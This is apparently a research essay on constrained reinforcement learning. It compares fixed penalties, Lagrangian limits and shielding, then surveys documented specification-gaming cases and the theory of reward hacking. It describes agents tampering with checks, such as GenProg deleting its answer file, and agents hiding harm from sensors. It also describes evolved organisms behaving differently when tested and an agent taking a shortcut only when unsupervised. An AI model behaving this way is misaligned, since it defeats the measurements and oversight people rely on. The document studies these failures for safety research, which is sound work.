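Suppose the designers of the delivery robot accept a broken vase on at most 5% of trips. The short route earns 8 points before any penalty and breaks the vase 10% of the time, so the robot can't always take it. The long route earns 4 points and breaks the vase 1% of the time, which leaves most of the allowance unused. If the robot takes the short route with probability p and the long route otherwise, the limit requires

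0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) ≤ 0.05

so p can be as high as 0.44. The robot then earns 4 + 4 × 0.44 points per trip, or about 5.8, and no other policy within the limit earns more.

A penalty can't reliably produce this policy. As λ rises past about 44.4, the best policy switches from always taking the short route to always taking the long one. At the switching point, both routes and every mixture of them score 3.56 points after the penalty, so the penalised reward gives the robot no reason to prefer the 44% mixture to breaking the vase on one trip in ten.

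### Why the right weight is not enough

This can seem to contradict a standard mathematical result. The Lagrangian of the problem charges a policy λ points for each unit of expected cost above the limit, and credits it λ points for each unit below:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

A policy that keeps to the limit never loses points under this formula, so for any λ, the highest value of L over all policies is at least the best return within the limit. For the delivery robot, that highest value is 8 when λ is 0, 7 when λ is 20, 5.8 when λ is 44.4, and 8 again when λ is 100. The lowest value, 5.8, equals the return of the best mixture. This agreement is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that it holds for a general class of randomised policies and holds approximately for sufficiently flexible neural networks.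 *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that it can fail when the designers are unsure how the environment behaves and want a guarantee for the worst case.

Duality gives the right λ and the value of the best policy, but doesn't identify the policy. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to believe that it does. He points out that a task with a single reward always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Some constrained problems have no deterministic solution, so no λ can turn them into ordinary single-reward tasks. For example, the best the delivery robot can do without randomising is to take the long route every time, which earns 4 points instead of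 5.8. Under the penalised reward, the 44% mixture ties for best with infinitely many other policies, most of which either break the limit or earn less than they could.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy breaks even, including always playing rock, so knowing the opponent's strategy doesn't reveal the one safe reply, which is also to play at random. A player who always chooses rock will lose once the opponent adapts. In a constrained problem, λ corresponds to the opponent. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes the problem as a game of this kind and shows that no fixed reward for states and actions can express such goals in general.

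Designers may not want a robot that picks its route at random. Szepesvári concedes that it is hard to get people to accept randomisation where they expect decisions to be reproducible and someone to be accountable for them. If the robot has to take the same route every time, the 5% limit selects the long one, and so does any λ between 44 and 400. The limit still helps when a delivery is worth only 6.3 points. No value of λ makes the long route best in that case, but it is the only fixed route that delivers the box within the limit, and it scores 0.3 points more than standing still.

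### The case against fixed penalties

In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Their argument covers deep learning in general, and their experiments train classifiers, not agents.

Their first argument uses a small example. The task is to find the angle x between 0° and 90° that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit of 0.5. The cosine falls as the angle grows, so the answer is the largest angle allowed, 30°. The penalty version drops the limit and minimises cos x + c sin x, where c is the penalty weight. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where the sine is twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, where the sine is well within the limit but the cosine is as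 large as it can be. If c is exactly 1, 0° and 90° tie for the minimum, so no value of c gives 30°.

The two ends resemble the robot's two routes, and randomising would help here too. Picking 0° half the time and 90° the other half makes the sine and cosine both average 0.5, and that cosine is better than the 0.87 at 30°. But half the choices break the limit badly, and someone who needs a single angle can't use an average. The example is therefore a stronger objection to penalties when the designers need one fixed solution than when an agent can randomise.

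The second argument for a hard limit is that a penalty's weight takes work to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with the requirement that at most 50% of its connections stay active. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly halved the range between the two on a logarithmic scale. After five more training runs, seven in all, they reached 50.5%, which was within the one percentage point of error they allowed. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method needed one run. The example is weaker evidence against penalties than it seems, because three of the seven runs met the requirement outright. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in every run, so leaving fewer connections active than the limit allowed barely reduced it.

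In a second experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalty weights tested came within a percentage point of that target. The closest gave an average of 75%, with 74% accuracy. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

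Their third argument, about accountability, may matter most for safety. If an engineer lowers the delivery robot's λ from 100 to 40 to speed up deliveries, the breakage rate rises from 1% to 10%, but the change looks like routine tuning. With a hard limit, the engineer would have to raise the written limit from 5% to 10% to get the same result, and other people could see and dispute that change.

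Ramirez and colleagues still accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. They also admit that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a limit met on the training data may not hold on new data, though a penalty has the same weakness. Their illustrative method failed on their cosine example until they added a damping term, which adds another number to tune.

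### How an algorithm adjusts the weight

That method is the Lagrangian approach, the most common way to train an agent under a limit. It treats λ as a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm changes during training until the agent meets the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. Each round of training has three steps:

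1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Train the policy on the penalised reward r − λc, as with a fixed penalty.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was above the limit, and lower it if the cost was below.

The third step uses the formula

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η (eta) is a step size that sets how fast λ moves. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm.

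Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ at 0, the step size is 100, and the robot adapts fully to each new λ before the next update. It takes the short route and breaks the vase on 10% of trips, so λ rises by 100 × (0.10 − 0.05), or 5 points. After nine updates λ is 45 and the robot switches to the long route. The breakage rate drops to 1%, λ falls by 4 to 41, and the robot switches back. From then on λ moves between 41 and 49. In every cycle of nine updates, the robot takes the short route for four (44%) and the long route for five, so the breakage rate averages exactly 5%. But the policy the engineers save when training stops will take the same route every time. If they stop while the robot is taking the short route, the saved policy will break the vase on 10% of trips.

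*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this cycling by including the multiplier λ in the state the agent observes. One policy can then choose different routes at different values of λ, and the choices can average out to the right mixture.

Szepesvári blames the relative speed of the updates. Most papers let the policy adapt quickly while λ changes slowly, as in the example above. When he simulated this on a problem with one state and two actions, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. It settled only when λ changed faster than the policy. He had not seen a complete proof that updating λ faster works, and the oscillations and slow convergence worried him even in that case.

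### Results on simulated robots and game characters

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the common order, in which λ changes slowly. They proved that training settles on a policy within the limit if, among other conditions, it can't get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit and that no small change would make safer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best one within the limit.

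One of their tests closely resembles the delivery example. A simulated Mars rover crosses a grid to a goal, and the shorter paths pass more rocks. The rover learned safer paths when the permitted chance of a crash was lower, and it learned them faster and more steadily than it did with a standard Lagrangian method.

They also trained six simulated robots to move forward while keeping average motor torque below 25% to save wear, and compared an adjusted λ with a few fixed ones. Each cell gives the torque and then the reward for four of the robots:

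| Robot | No penalty | λ fixed at 0.1 | λ adjusted in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%; 2,990 | 13.9%; −0.4 | 26.7%; 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%; 1,313 | 16.6%; 1,012 | 15.2%; 1,032 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%; 617 | 28.5%; 1,152 | 24.3%; 606 |
| Walker | 24.6%; 3,364 | 13.6%; 824 | 25.2%; 592 |

The same fixed weight reduced the ant's reward by less than a quarter, left the half-cheetah with no reward, and didn't bring the humanoid under the limit. This is further evidence that weights don't carry over between tasks. The evidence for the adjusted λ is weaker. Training with it ended slightly above the limit on three of the six robots. On the walker, training with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as training with the adjusted λ. Tessler and colleagues also didn't test any fixed weights between 0.00001 and 0.1, where a good one might lie.

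Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied video game characters. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. When the marker was the only requirement, the agent met it with all seven weights and also performed the task well with many of them. With two requirements, the agent met both and performed well with only 2 of the 49 combinations of weights. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met them all and performed well.

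Roy and colleagues then switched to limits on the share of steps on which something happens. A designer can choose "on lava at most 1% of the time" without knowing the scale of the reward. Trained with the Lagrangian method, the agent met each of five such limits when they were imposed one at a time. With all five together, it kept within the limits but failed the task entirely, so a limit can lead to the same inaction as a heavy penalty. They fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short of that, the algorithm also gave more weight to the task reward. With this addition, the agent met all the limits and completed the task, and a version with four limits also worked on a much larger map.

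They also gave an agent an impossible limit, never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. Scaling the weights so they always added up to 1 prevented this. Ramirez and colleagues see some use in such growth, because a multiplier that keeps rising often means the limit can't be met.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei made a broader comparison in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), in which simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards and fragile objects. They tested several algorithms on its 18 constrained tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps on average per 1,000-step episode, and scored each relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored unsafe steps. The Lagrangian version of PPO took only 2.6% as many unsafe steps above the limit as ordinary PPO, but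 earned 24% of its return. The Lagrangian version of another algorithm, TRPO, did a little better on both measures. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update, earned 78% of PPO's return but took 59% as many unsafe steps above the limit.

Some of the lost return is unavoidable if the robots are to be safe, since the unconstrained ones scored well partly by driving through hazards. Nobody knows how much return a perfect policy could get within the limit. But on the tasks with a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO got essentially no return, although ordinary PPO could make the robot walk. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking at all.

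Later work found similar results. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, found Lagrangian methods the most effective at safety, though they had trouble learning the task on robot arms. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate among those that learn without a model of the environment. Methods with formal guarantees often need restrictive assumptions, such as a starting policy that is already safe.

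### Why the multiplier keeps swinging

Engineers who set a limit instead of λ still have to choose the step size, and *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found two popular Lagrangian methods sensitive to it. With a small step, the agent can spend much of its training above the limit. A large step makes λ overshoot, and the agent becomes too cautious until λ falls again.

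The basic update to λ adds up past violations, so λ stays high for a while after the agent has become safe. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) borrowed a fix from control engineering, making the update also respond to the size of the current violation and to whether the cost is rising or falling. They reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning.

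The problem is still open. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports up to 74% fewer violations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says instability is a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier, and a worse one when a network learns a separate multiplier for every state. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to the formula. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in the multiplier λ, so its minimum is at zero when the average cost is below the limit and at the largest permitted λ when the cost is above it. A method that follows the formula exactly therefore applies no penalty until the agent has broken the limit.

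### What an average can hide

A limit on expected cost applies to the average across episodes. An average of 25 unsafe steps could mean 25 in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the others. A limit of 25 allows both patterns, even if the second includes a disaster.

*Saute RL* shows that a method can lower the average safety cost while leaving the worst episodes nearly as bad. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, an agent with no safety limit had an average cost of 19.9 per episode during training, with the worst tenth of episodes at 52 or more and the worst hundredth at 68 or more. With a Lagrangian method, these figures were 16.7, 51 and 64. The paper's own method aims to keep every episode within a budget by telling the agent how much of the budget remains. Its average cost was 0.22, at least 99% of episodes had no safety cost, and performance on the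 task was about the same.

Designers can also limit the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) keeps a record of recent episodes and raises λ when the worst of them cost too much. In the car task, a method of this kind cut the average cost to 1.0, but the worst 1% of episodes still cost at least 39. Rare disasters are still as hard to learn from as they are under a large penalty.

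These limits also hold better for the finished policy than during training. The delivery robot spent its first nine rounds on the short route, breaking the vase at twice the permitted rate, because λ had to rise before the limit had any effect. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". That is acceptable in a simulator, where nothing real is damaged.

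### A limit on a badly measured cost

A hard limit doesn't help if the recorded cost is wrong. A robot that hides every vase it breaks has a recorded cost of zero, so it satisfies any limit.

Partial concealment can be worse under a limit than under a penalty. Suppose the sensor misses 60% of breakages. The short route then has a recorded rate of 4%, which is within the 5% limit, so λ falls to zero and the robot takes the short route on every trip. A fixed λ of 200 would still have kept it on the long route, because the short route would return 0 points (8 − 0.04 × 200) and the long one 3.2 (4 − 0.004 × 200). A fixed penalty still applies in full to every breakage the sensor records, whereas an adjustable one falls when the recorded rate is below the limit, so an agent that learns to hide some of its breakages also reduces the penalty for the rest.

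Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", because somebody still has to specify the cost. They reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that a learned cost will transfer between tasks more easily than a learned reward, since a robot should avoid hitting people whatever it is building. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because the simulator records every unsafe step correctly.

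### Blocking actions outright

Shielding blocks unsafe actions instead of penalizing them or limiting them on average. A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, both during and after training. A simple version limits how far a ventilator policy may change a setting in one step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields automatically from a safety rule written in formal logic. The shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, and it improved learning in most of the paper's experiments.

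If the robot slides two squares on a wet floor, the shield has to stop it before the final move into the vase. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes the usual way to calculate which actions to block as a game between the agent and its environment. A state counts as safe if the agent can stay safe forever from there, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only the actions that keep the agent in safe states.

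A shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions lead to a breakage and when, whereas a penalty needs only a sensor that reports a breakage after it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls this need for a model the main downside of shielding and argues that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment. If the model has the vase in the wrong place, the shield will block harmless moves and permit the harmful one.

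The worst-case guarantee can also be too strict. The delivery robot's long route still breaks the vase on 1% of trips, so a shield that rules out every possible breakage would leave the robot standing still. The designers could instead forbid only the short route, but they would first have to know that it is the dangerous one.

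## How have agents gamed penalties?

Agents have gamed penalties in five main ways. They have avoided the sensor that records the harm, avoided the penalised event without doing the task, ended the episode early, accepted the penalty because the reward outweighed it, and caused a different harm that carried no penalty. Designers can usually prevent any one of these by changing the reward, but the change often makes another possible.

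Most of the well-known cases appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list kept by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. Reward hacking is the form it takes in reinforcement learning. The list also covers evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a population of programs and keep the ones that score best. They are relevant because any method that searches for high scores can find the same gaps between an objective and its intended outcome. The sources range from research papers to a tweet, and people submit cases because they are striking, so the list can't show how often penalties fail.

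### Avoiding the sensor

In 2018 a Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, "because there are no bumpers on the back". This is an anecdote without supporting code or measurements. Peter Vamplew described a similar case in a 2004 paper, involving a Lego robot that could only turn left, turn right or move forward. The robot earned reward for staying on a track, and it learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, which let it avoid following the track around a curve.

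Whether or not the Roomba story is accurate, it shows how a penalty can increase the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the vacuum earns 10 points a minute for speed in either direction, and hits the furniture once a minute driving forwards and three times a minute driving backwards. If only forward collisions are penalised, at λ points each, driving forwards earns 10 − λ points a minute and driving backwards earns 10. Any penalty therefore favours driving backwards, which causes three times as many collisions, and raising λ strengthens that incentive.

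A rear bumper would close this gap, but the robot could then earn the full reward by circling in an empty part of the room, because the reward depends on speed and collisions, not on dirt collected. Penalising reverse movement would also work, but it would discourage the robot from reversing when it needed to back out of a corner.

A sensor can also fail at the top of its range. In a 1998 experiment by Robert Feldt, an evolutionary algorithm designed programs for landing aircraft in a simulator. Some of the programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, an error called overflow. The simulator recorded these forces as zero and gave the landing a perfect score. Recording them as the largest storable value instead would remove the false zeros, but all forces above that value would get the same penalty, so programs would have no incentive to limit the force beyond that point.

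Software can pass a check by tampering with it. A 2013 paper by Westley Weimer describes GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code by trial and error. One of its tests compared the repaired program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg found a repair that deleted the file and output nothing, which counted as a match. Making the file impossible to delete would prevent this, but if the repaired program can still read the file, it can copy the answers.

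Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a thought experiment in which a cleaning robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, shuts its eyes. Osei's small simulation, in which an agent covered dirt with a rug, is the closest thing to a test of this. Designers could instead reward the robot for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin, but *AI Safety 101* points out that it might then make its own rubbish to throw away.

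Potential-based shaping suggests a way to stop a cleaning robot from gaining points by making messes and then cleaning them up. Designers could score the robot on the change in the amount of mess, so that making a mess loses as many points as cleaning it up earns. But the robot still needs a camera to measure the change, and covering the lens would count as a sudden improvement. If designers also penalised a covered lens, the robot might spend its time looking at a clean corner.

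Agents can also game a penalty that depends on a person being present. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a test called the absent supervisor, in which a shortcut costs the agent points only when a supervisor is present. The agent maximizes its reward by going the long way when the supervisor is there and taking the shortcut otherwise. A separate performance function, which the agent never sees, counts the shortcut as a fault in both cases. If the agent couldn't tell whether the supervisor was present, it would have to weigh the average penalty against the points the shortcut saved. With a supervisor there half the time, a 30-point penalty would deter the agent only if the shortcut saved less than 15 points.

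### Avoiding the penalised event without doing the task

The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried something like hiding the supervisor. He wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to replicate faster. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, his system paused after each mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

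Some organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs, so they survived and replicated quickly outside it. Ofria then randomised the inputs to make the test harder to detect. The organisms that evolved next performed the tasks that sped up their replication only sometimes, so some passed the test by luck.

*Specification Gaming Examples* links this work to a 2001 paper by Wilke and colleagues and credits the story to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field. The story is therefore a recollection of real research, stronger evidence than the tweet but weaker than a measured result.

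Testing each mutant several times would help, but it would favour organisms that cheat less often. An organism that speeds up half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test and about a 3% chance of passing five in a row, while one that speeds up a tenth of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five. Measuring replication in the organisms' normal environment would remove the difference between test and ordinary life. However, if the measurement covered only part of an organism's life, the organism could still replicate slowly during that period and speed up later.

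Other agents have avoided the penalised event every time but still failed at the task. In a 2017 blog post, David Ha, who writes as Otoro, described a simulated four-legged robot evolved to carry a ball on its back. It dropped the ball into a leg joint, where the ball couldn't fall to the ground, and wiggled across the floor. Requiring the ball to touch the robot's back would rule this out, but might favour a robot that stands still to keep the ball balanced. In 2018, a developer used the Unity game engine to build a pancake-making robot, which learned to throw the pancake as high as possible to maximise the pancake's time off the ground. If the designer penalised height, the safest policy could be never to flip the pancake. Both are demonstrations by individual developers, and the behaviour was visible on video.

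The Tetris case comes from Tom Murphy's 2013 paper *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy*. His program, which didn't use reinforcement learning, looked for numbers in the console's memory that went up while a person played, then searched for button presses that would raise them further. Murphy set no explicit penalty for losing, but a lost game made those numbers worse. Kotaku describes how the program played Tetris by dropping pieces at random as fast as it could, without trying to clear lines. When the next piece was about to end the game, the program paused and never resumed.

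Without a pause button, the program would have had to lose or find another way to avoid it. When it was about to lose an ice hockey game, it exploited a bug that made an opposing player disappear, forcing a draw. In games without such a bug, standing still can have the same effect as pausing. In SafeLife, for example, many trained agents score worse than one that never acts, according to Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*.

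A designer might also deduct points for every second that passes, so that pausing lowers the agent's score. But the agent can then score higher by losing quickly.

### Ending the episode early

A simulated wolf that killed itself instead of hunting became famous on the Chinese internet. Each wolf in the simulation earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 0.1 points for every second it took to do so, and lost 1 point for running into a boulder, which ended its life. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into boulders.

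The rewards can be compared with a short calculation. Let D be the penalty for dying, G the reward for reaching the goal, p the probability of reaching it, c the charge per second, and T the average number of seconds the agent would otherwise go on playing. If it dies at once, its return is −D. If it plays on, its expected return is pG − cT. Dying is better when −D is greater than pG − cT, or

D + pG < cT

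For the wolf, D is 1, G is 10 and c is 0.1, so the condition is 1 + 10p < 0.1T. Multiplying by 10 gives T > 10 + 100p. With one sheep to catch and no discounting, the boulder is the better choice in these cases:

| Chance of catching the sheep | The boulder scores higher if the chase would last more than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 seconds |
| 10% | 20 seconds |
| 50% | 60 seconds |
| 100% | 110 seconds |

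The wolf also incurs the time penalty on its way to the boulder, so a boulder three seconds away adds three seconds to each figure. Discounting also raises the threshold. For a wolf that never catches anything, a discount factor γ of 0.99 per second raises it only from 10 seconds to about 10.5. With γ at 0.9, even endless time penalties add up to only 1 point, the same as the boulder penalty, so dying early never scores higher.

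The table suggests that the training was mostly at fault. An untrained wolf hardly ever catches a sheep, so hitting the boulder scores higher in any game longer than about 10 seconds. A skilled wolf that catches the sheep 90% of the time in an average of 15 seconds has an expected return of 7.5 points, compared with −1 for hitting the boulder. Sdust, one of the designers, also blamed too few rounds of training. With more training, the wolf did learn to catch sheep.

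Krakovna, quoted in Kotaku, reserves the term "specification gaming" for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The wolf doesn't really qualify by that standard, because hunting was probably the best policy under its reward. It is more like the half-trained agents that learn to stand still. The evidence is also informal, since ChinAI was translating a news article that drew on Sdust's video.

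A larger penalty for hitting the boulder would have removed the incentive to do so during training. If the game stops after 60 seconds, time penalties total at most 6 points, so any boulder penalty D above 6 makes hitting the boulder the worst outcome, even for a wolf that never catches anything. But a wolf early in training would then mainly learn to avoid boulders, even when a sheep runs close to one.

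The designers could also keep subtracting the time penalty for the rest of the 60 seconds after a wolf dies. Every wolf that dies would then lose 7 points in total, 1 for the boulder and 6 for the full minute. This would remove the reason to die early without a large D. But a wolf that dies after 2 seconds would score the same as one that dies after 58, so a wolf that can't yet hunt would get no reward for surviving longer.

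The inequality applies to any penalty per step, including a penalty per question, which can lead clinical language models to ask too few. It doesn't explain the other well-known case, an agent that played Road Runner, a video game in which the player controls a bird that collects birdseed while a coyote chases it. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the agent as killing itself at the end of Level 1 to avoid losing in Level 2. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives a slightly different explanation. If the bird dies at the right moment, the game sends it back to repeat part of Level 1. The agent died to repeat that part because it earned more points there than it could on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

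This is one of the better documented cases, since Saunders and colleagues saw the behaviour in their own experiments and credit its discovery to a 2016 paper by Bellemare and colleagues. The game took away a life for each death but deducted no points. Counting the points in each part of Level 1 only once would remove the reward for replaying it. But an agent that died by accident would then earn nothing until it got back to where it had died, so it would have less to learn from when it most needed practice.

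### Paying the penalty

If dying lets an agent replay a level worth 500 points more than Level 2, a death penalty of 300 points still leaves it 200 points ahead. Dying remains the best policy, even though the sensor works and the agent loses the 300 points every time. Most of the self-driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined had the same weakness, because they scored a crash halfway to the destination higher than staying parked.

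Sometimes an agent accepts a penalty because the harmful act earns enough reward to offset it. In a 2018 paper by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, an evolutionary algorithm played Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by falling off. The agent learned to jump off the edge so that an enemy followed it. Killing the enemy this way earned enough points for an extra life, which replaced the lost one, and the agent repeated the trick forever. Murphy's program also gave up a life on purpose, in the game Bubble Bobble, because the game then moved it to the starting position. Giving no points in Q*bert for an enemy that falls after the player would remove the incentive for the loop, but it would also remove the reward for luring enemies over the edge safely.

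If a penalty is larger than anything an agent could gain, the agent can never benefit overall by accepting it. Saunders and colleagues tried penalties of this size in two games. In Road Runner, the penalty for dying on Level 1 was 15,000 more than the best return their agents had achieved. In the table-tennis game Pong, the penalty for moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen was 46 more than the best return. That move is harmless in the ordinary game, but penalising it gave them a simple test.

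The penalised events became much rarer than for agents with no penalty and no human oversight, which had more than 10,000 in each game. But the rate didn't appear to fall to zero.

In Pong, an agent penalized for moving to the bottom of the screen learned to stay away but later went back, repeatedly. Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new experience. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it stopped receiving examples of what happened there. The probability that it would make the forbidden move then drifted between one in a billion and 30%. When the probability was high enough, the agent made the move, was penalized and learned to avoid it again.

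They checked this by switching off learning in a trained agent. With learning on, the agent tried to enter the forbidden area about once in 80 episodes. With learning off, it tried about once in 300, and when they also made it always choose its most probable action, it stopped trying altogether. With learning on, always choosing the most probable action raised the rate to about once in 13 episodes.

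An agent that keeps incurring a penalty may have forgotten its earlier accidents, rather than learned that the reward outweighs the penalty. In Pong, the penalty was already large enough, and raising it wouldn't have prevented the forgetting. Ending the training would, but the agent then couldn't adapt if the environment changed. Mixing old accidents back into the training data might be better, although the engineers would have to decide which ones to keep.

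Some learning algorithms don't allow large penalties. For the game Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues used an algorithm that clips every positive reward to +1 and every negative one to −1, so a penalty of −1,000 would become −1. They penalised the agent for shooting its own defensive barriers, but the penalty could never count for more than a single reward for shooting an enemy. Turning off the clipping would preserve the penalty's size, but one very large value among many small ones can disrupt learning, as Saunders and colleagues warn.

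### Causing a harm that has no penalty

A penalty on one kind of harm makes every other kind relatively more rewarding. Walter, the model that wrote social media posts for Krishnan and Evans, switched to a new fault each time they penalised the last one.

An older example comes from PolyWorld, a simulation of artificial life that Larry Yaeger described in 1994. The simulated creatures needed energy to survive, but giving birth used none. One species evolved to stay in roughly the same place and mate, producing offspring that it could eat or use to produce more food. No one designed this energy requirement as a safety penalty, but the creatures got around it in the same way, by getting energy through the one activity that used none. Subtracting the energy in each newborn from its parent would stop the species from gaining energy this way. If too much were subtracted, the creatures might stop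 breeding and die out.

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments (Baker and colleagues, 2019), simulated players could move boxes and ramps. The hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly unless the designers explicitly penalised leaving the play area. But a penalty for players who leave doesn't cover objects, and the hiders also learned to exploit the simulated physics to push the ramps out of the area so that the seekers couldn't use them. The designers could penalise this too, but a hider that accidentally knocked a ramp over the boundary would then lose points and might learn to avoid ramps.

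Removing the ramps helped the hiders hide, so they were doing the task. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the designers wanted players to win by any means the simulator allowed. The same question comes up whenever a designer adds a penalty after seeing unexpected behavior, because the penalty may correct a real fault or only rule out a solution the designer hadn't thought of.

### A boat that collected bonuses

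In the best-known case of reward hacking, the agent exploited a reward rather than avoiding a penalty. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, OpenAI, 2016) describes an experiment, with video, in which an agent was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for progress around it. The agent learned to circle in one place, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race and kept crashing into other boats and catching fire, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

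The circling bicycle had the same fault, a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly. Rewarding each target only once would have stopped the boat from circling, but the agent would still have had no reason to finish after collecting every target, so the designers would also have needed a reward for crossing the line. If they had added a time penalty, an inexperienced agent that rarely finished could have scored higher by ending the race early, as the wolf did, if the game allowed it.

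A penalty for crashing might not have stopped the circling, because the agent could still gain more points from the targets than it lost by crashing. If a lap earned 30 points and involved one crash, the agent would keep crashing unless the penalty was at least 30 points or it found a way to circle without crashing.

Gamed bonuses are often easier to notice than gamed penalties. An agent can keep collecting a bonus, so its score may rise higher than intended play could achieve, as the boat's did. A penalty can't fall below zero, and the vacuum that drives backwards gets the same zero penalty as one that has learned to steer around the furniture, because neither has any recorded collisions. To tell them apart, somebody has to watch the robot or add a sensor that the reward doesn't use.

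## Can a penalised reward be made impossible to game?

Changing a reward to block one trick often makes room for another. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, under broad conditions, no changes can make a useful reward impossible to game unless it ends up ranking every possible policy as the true objective does.

### The definition and the theorem

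Let J_true(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J_proxy(π) its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Whether one exists depends on the environment and on which policies are available. The learning algorithm doesn't matter, because the definition concerns only whether such a pair exists.

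Two kinds of proxy pass this test easily. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so switching policies can't raise it, but it can't train an agent. An equivalent reward ranks all policies as the true reward does. Doubling the true reward or adding potential-based shaping to it produces an equivalent reward.

The main theorem is that no other proxy passes if the set of available policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and all the policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. The set of all policies that give every action a nonzero probability qualifies. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step, but almost nothing about how the environment responds to actions.

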